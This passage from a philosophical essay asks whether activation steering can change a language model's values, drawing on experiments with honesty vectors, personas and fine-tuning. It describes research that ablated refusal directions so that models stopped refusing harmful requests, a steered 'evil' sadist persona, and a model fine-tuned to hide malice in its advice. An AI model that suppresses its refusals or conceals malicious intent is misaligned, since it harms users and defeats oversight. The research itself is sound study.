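A general style of disclosure could explain much of the table. The training scenarios rewarded admitting a failure, and AuditBench rewards admitting a hidden behaviour. MASK fits this explanation slightly less well because it tests whether a model sticks to what it believes, but an inclination to admit things would also help there.

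The misaligned model offers a way to compare the other explanations. If the vector restored the default assistant persona as a whole, it should have repaired most of the model's bad behaviour. If it affected only honesty, the rest should have stayed about the same. Before the fine-tuning, the model scored 56% on honesty and gave no misaligned answers. With the vector, the fine-tuned model was more honest than that but still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so the vector didn't simply restore the old assistant. It might have introduced a different, more honest persona. Honest characters in human writing tend to be decent in other ways too, which could explain why misaligned answers fell by about half. But strong steering in any direction might disrupt bad behaviour, so the comparison needs a random vector of the same size.

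Researchers could better distinguish honesty from a style of disclosure by falsely accusing the steered model of a mistake. For example, they could tell the model that it had checked a piece of code correctly, then have the user insist that it missed a security hole. The model should deny the mistake if steering has strengthened a standard of honesty, but it may apologise for something it didn't do if steering has only made it more inclined to admit fault.

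## Whether a temporary change can be a change of values, and whose

An assistant that owned up to real mistakes and denied invented ones would seem to hold honesty as a standard. But if someone switched the vector off, it would go back to being warm and vague with novelists. A sceptic could turn this into a general argument that steering never changes values:

1. Values are lasting dispositions.
2. A model's weights fix its lasting dispositions.
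3. Steering leaves the weights alone.
4. So steering can't change a model's values.

If the argument is sound, no test of what a steered model chooses, gives up or resists could show a change of values. Each premise is partly true, but not true enough to make the argument sound.

### How long a value has to last

A value has to hold across situations, but it may not have to last. Someone who becomes a committed pacifist on Monday and dies in a car crash on Tuesday was still a pacifist on Monday night, because they would have refused to fight no matter who asked. A steered assistant could likewise be honest across many kinds of situations during one afternoon's conversation. Duration is still some evidence of whether an attitude is a value. If someone were a pacifist only for the ten minutes after each cup of coffee, we would suspect that the coffee had changed their mood rather than their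 values.

A disposition may be the assistant's own even if the researcher keeps it going, since people's dispositions can depend on outside help too. Someone with an underactive thyroid may be patient with their children only while taking tablets for it, and few of us would say that the patience isn't really theirs.

### What the weights leave open

The weights determine how a model responds to any combination of text and added vectors. In that sense, the unsteered assistant already has a disposition to be candid when steered. But what a model does in the situations it actually faces depends on more than its weights. If a company runs a model behind the same system prompt for a year, its customers will see a fairly stable character that the weights alone wouldn't have produced.

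Within a conversation, some dispositions also depend on stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had started describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the cache, which stores the results of processing it, moving the entries for the model's own words about 15% towards the default assistant. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a "language model" every time. On twelve other questions, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the ordinary assistant) to 9 (the character that claims to be conscious).

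Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary. If the results hold up, steering a model for ten turns could still influence the eleventh, after the researcher has stopped steering, because the activations from those ten turns remain in the cache. This influence would shrink if the software rebuilt the cache from the text without the vector, as companies often do when a conversation moves to another server.

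### A steering vector as a bias term

Many parts of a network compute their output from an input x like this:

y = Wx + b

Here W is a grid of weights, and b, the bias, is a list of numbers that the network adds whatever the input is. Training can set both. Adding a steering vector to the output gives

(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

If a developer replaces b with b + αv and saves the model, the saved model will therefore give exactly the same output as the steered model for every input, without steering. In the two-number model, the honesty vector (2, 1) at strength 2 adds (4, 2) to the state. Changing the bias from (0, 0) to (4, 2) does the same.

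We can imagine two assistants that give the novelist the same reply. Someone keeps adding a vector to the first one's activations, while the second has that vector built into its weights as a bias. The computation is the same, so if the second has new values, it is hard to see why the first lacks them while the steering is on. The changes do differ in how long they last and in who has to maintain them.

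Many current models have no bias at the relevant place, so a developer would have to add one. The code in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does this by storing the steering vector as a trainable parameter that a layer adds to its output. Steering is exactly equivalent to adding a bias only when the researcher adds the same vector at every token. Steering only the reply, or steering more strongly when the model is less honest, would take more than a bias. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that the location matters too, because training adjusts a bias differently when it sits inside a layer that processes it further before adding the result to the residual stream.

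Most changes to the weights don't amount to adding a constant vector, though. Changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔWx to the output, which varies with the input x. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), on image models, describes the simplest case, in which the change acts like a steering vector with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, find that small changes to weights and to activations have closely related effects, but that each can produce functions the other can't, even when the steering varies with the activations.

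Whether a steering change depends on the input could matter for values, because someone can value honesty and still bluff at poker. An input-dependent change could capture that directly, while a constant vector is the same for every input. But later layers may respond to the vector differently in different situations, so it can still produce flexible behaviour.

### When training amounts to steering

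Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without telling it which were which. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. They then tested whether the model could identify itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

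The researchers measured what a LoRA correction to a single layer added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always pointed in the same direction. In the model trained to play safe, that direction promoted words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Steering vectors trained from scratch worked at least as well as LoRA on this test. A developer who trained the model to be cautious in this way would, in effect, have given it a steering vector.

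In another experiment, a vector made the model take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and avoid them when it didn't, even though the researchers added the vector every time. The vector worked on nearly all new examples of the same kind. So a constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the situation.

These results make it hard to accept that fine-tuning can change a model's values while steering, by its nature, cannot. But they come from narrow tasks in one model, and vectors extracted from the LoRA corrections generalised less reliably than the corrections themselves. The results also don't show that the long training that gives an assistant its character can be reduced to one vector.

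Steering can also change a model's weights indirectly. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered a "teacher" model towards a trait, such as a love of a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything related to the trait and used LoRA to train an unsteered copy, the "student", on what was left. The student often acquired the teacher's preference. In related experiments that used a prompt to give the teacher its preference, training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the prompt had shifted the teacher's. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the vectors transferred more weakly and the student no longer acquired the trait. Premise 3 is therefore true of steering itself, but a developer who trains a model on a steered model's text may make the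 change last.

### What happens to steering built into the weights

If values have to last, it matters how well a built-in steering effect survives further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at an ICLR 2026 workshop and reached similar conclusions.

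Glass and colleagues didn't add constant vectors. To suppress refusals, they found a refusal direction d and removed some or all of what the layers write along it. Full removal changes the weights to

W' = W − d(dᵀW)

where dᵀW picks out the part of the weights that writes along d. To make answers shorter, they instead amplified what the layers already wrote along a brevity direction. They then trained the edited models further in one of two ways. Some learned from example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Others learned from the scores that a reward model gave their replies. The table shows averages across the five models.

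| | Original model | After the edit | Then trained on examples | Then trained on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

On average, training on examples undid much of the change to refusals but left most of the change in answer length. Glass and colleagues think this is because the examples included refusals but little that encouraged long answers. The models differed widely. SOLAR-10.7B went back to its original behaviour on both measures, while Llama-3-8B kept just over half of the change to refusals and all of the change in length. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that training on scores undoes less of the change.

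Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even in models that had gone back to refusing. These models must have recovered refusal in some other way, which the researchers didn't identify. They suggest that the models may still have had working circuits for refusal. If so, the edit had blocked the disposition to refuse without removing it.

This complicates premise 2, because the change in the weights lasted but the disposition it produced often didn't. Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting value. Glass and colleagues didn't include models that had learned brevity through ordinary training, so we can't tell whether brevity from built-in steering is more fragile.

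### Currents, drugs and Johnny Cash

Doctors and scientists also change brains temporarily. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. In people, this region tracks value rather than salience. A weak current raised the value that the monkeys gave to individual offers, and their choices shifted accordingly. A strong current disrupted how they valued and compared the offers, and made their choices more variable. Steering similarly has useful effects at moderate strengths and causes incoherence at high ones.

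The experiment shows that an outside intervention can change how much an animal values something, not just how much the animal notices it. But stimulating this region can also change choices without changing values. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison between offers while leaving the value of each offer unchanged.

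"Value" here means what an offer is worth to the monkey, which is closer to a preference than to a standard such as honesty. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, one of the researchers, told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably underlies people's choices about which candidate to vote for or which career to pursue. Even if he is right, an electric current that changed a voter's choice of candidate wouldn't by itself give the voter new political principles.

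Human cases can help us understand such a change. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old who had electrodes implanted to stimulate the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The patient suddenly developed a marked preference for Johnny Cash's music and didn't tire of it. We would naturally say that the patient's taste had changed. If the stimulator failed and the old taste came back, we would still say that the patient had liked Johnny Cash while it was on.

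This is only one patient, and a taste in music isn't a value in the relevant sense. But the case is a good counterexample to the idea that a preference can't be someone's own if a device maintains it. The patient who gambles because of a dopamine drug for Parkinson's disease is different. If they hate gambling and still care most about their savings and their family, the drug has added a craving without changing their values.

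Both changes come from outside and may depend on continued treatment, so neither fact explains why we describe them differently. How each change fits with the rest of the person matters more. Suppose the drug had also led the gambler to cancel their insurance, admire daring in other people and defend all this as the right way to live. We would then have some reason to say that the gambler's values had changed, even if they changed back when the doctor lowered the dose. The same applies to steering. An honesty vector could add something like a craving to confess, or it could give the assistant a standard that it endorses and applies widely. We can't determine which it has done from the fact that someone can switch it off.

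### Whose values would they be?

We know who has the gambler's craving, but it is less clear what would have the values in a language model's case, because a model may be holding thousands of conversations at once and playing very different characters in some of them. Beckmann and Butlin discuss which of the things involved, if any, we should count as a mind. The same things are candidates for what could have values.

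The obvious candidate for what holds the values is the model itself, the function that the weights and architecture define. Beckmann and Butlin report several objections from the philosopher David Chalmers. A model behaves so differently in different conversations that no coherent set of beliefs and desires describes it. It is also an abstract thing that doesn't change during a conversation. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, since one conversation can move between several computers and one computer can handle many conversations.

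The next candidate is the model as it runs in a single conversation, which they call a virtual instance. They defend this view by pointing to the information the cache carries forward. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it guided the words leading up to the rhyme. This is something like an intention that lasts from one word to the next.

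However, the same conversation can contain more than one character. *The assistant axis* (Christina Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Beckmann and Butlin describe, had models play 275 roles and compared the roles' average activations. A few directions accounted for most of the differences between roles. In Gemma 2 27B, four covered 70% of the variation. The main direction ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

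Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of this space, each with its own coherent dispositions. They call these personas, and think there is some evidence for three: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona, and one that claims to be conscious. This leads to two more candidates for what counts as a mind. The first is a persona within one conversation, so a conversation that moves from the assistant to the evil persona contains two minds in succession. The second is the set of mechanisms behind a persona, wherever the model adopts it, so one assistant mind is present in thousands of conversations.

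They don't choose between the virtual instance and the two persona views. They support the virtual instance with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe. We usually say that he survived as a changed man. He also kept his memories, much as a new persona keeps access to everything earlier in the conversation. An argument for the persona views is that a persona has much more consistent values than a conversation that switches between personas. But the view that a persona is one mind across many conversations depends on the regions having real boundaries, and there is still little evidence that they do.

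### One preference vector, many personas

Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference vector to the default assistant's choices, but they also tested it on other characters. They gave Gemma-3-27B six persona prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist called Damien Kross (the "evil" persona). The evil persona's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but the vector still predicted them from the activations, with a weak positive correlation of 0.24.

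Steering worked on every persona, raising the probability of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95% on average. Gilg and colleagues also made the evil persona choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Adding the vector during open-ended conversation had a different effect from adding it to one of two tasks. A judge rated how evil the replies were, with 1 as the lowest score. The average rose from 3.1 to 4.9 under the evil persona but stayed at 1.0 under the default assistant at every strength. So the vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours, rather than carry particular values such as cruelty.

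Some of the rise in evilness may come from the assistant giving way to the evil persona, rather than from that persona becoming worse. The researchers chose questions to give the model nothing to refuse, but in the example they publish, the unsteered model refuses to play the sadist and says that meaning comes from connection and empathy. With steering, it speaks as Damien Kross and enthuses about screams. On the persona views, this switch would be one mind replacing another, without either changing its values.

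If all the personas drew on one underlying set of preferences, the model itself would be a better candidate for having values. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of this by taking a probe fitted to one persona and using it on another. The probe's errors leaned towards the persona it was fitted to, and did not lean especially towards the default assistant. They therefore found no evidence of a single agent with its own preferences behind the personas.

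Training may create personas that prompts do not. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist that picked the harmful task 78% of the time. A probe fitted to the default assistant failed to predict the sadist's preferences (correlation −0.10), and a probe fitted to the sadist failed to predict the assistant's (0.05). This is some evidence that changing the weights can do more than move a model along directions it already has. But the experiment tested only whether probes could predict preferences, and steering had not worked on that model. In a smaller Llama model, a probe fitted to the original assistant also predicted the preferences of fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice in its advice. The failure may therefore be due more to the Qwen model or that particular training than to fine-tuning in general.

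### When the meaning of a direction shifts

A vector's meaning may change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen et al., January 2026) reports that a direction separating true statements from false ones can reorganise as the conversation goes on, to fit the role the model is playing. If an assistant gradually slips into the role of a conspiracy theorist, a direction that first marked what is true might come to mark what the conspiracy theorist would say is true.

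A fixed honesty vector could then have different effects at the beginning and end of a long conversation. Some roles seem too shallow to cause this. Beckmann and Butlin cite another 2026 study, by Sturgeon and colleagues, in which models played historical figures convincingly while their representations of truth stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. Researchers who steer for honesty should therefore rebuild the vector late in a conversation and check that it points the same way as the original.

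### How the verdict depends on the bearer

Suppose an honesty vector passes every other test, so that the steered assistant applies honesty widely, gives things up for it and stands by it. Whether this is a change of values still depends on what the values belong to.

| What has the values | Steering during one conversation | The same vector saved as a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its values stay the same | Strictly speaking, this is a different model |
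| The model in one conversation | Its values can change | Each new conversation starts with the new values |
| A persona in one conversation | Its values change if the same persona remains | Each new persona starts with the new values |
| A persona across all conversations | At most, one of its many branches changes | Its values can change everywhere |

The argument from weights is strongest if the values belong to the model. But if the weights define the model, training can't change its values either, because new weights make a new model. We could avoid this by treating successive versions as one model, as people usually do when they say that a company has updated its model. Saving a steering vector as a permanent bias could then change the model's values, and the sceptic would have to explain why adding the same vector temporarily could not.

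If the bearer of the values is the model in one conversation, the objection that steering is temporary is much weaker. A vector applied throughout the conversation is present for the bearer's whole existence. It could help determine the bearer's values, but it would be odd to say that it *changes* them, since the bearer never had any others. Steering that begins partway through could change them in the ordinary sense.

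On the view that a mind is a persona in one conversation, we also need to know whether steering keeps the assistant or replaces it with another persona. Researchers could check this by tracking the model's position along the assistant axis as they increase the strength of the honesty vector. If the model stays in the assistant's region while it becomes more candid with the novelist, the assistant has probably changed. A sudden move to another region would suggest that a blunter persona has replaced the assistant.
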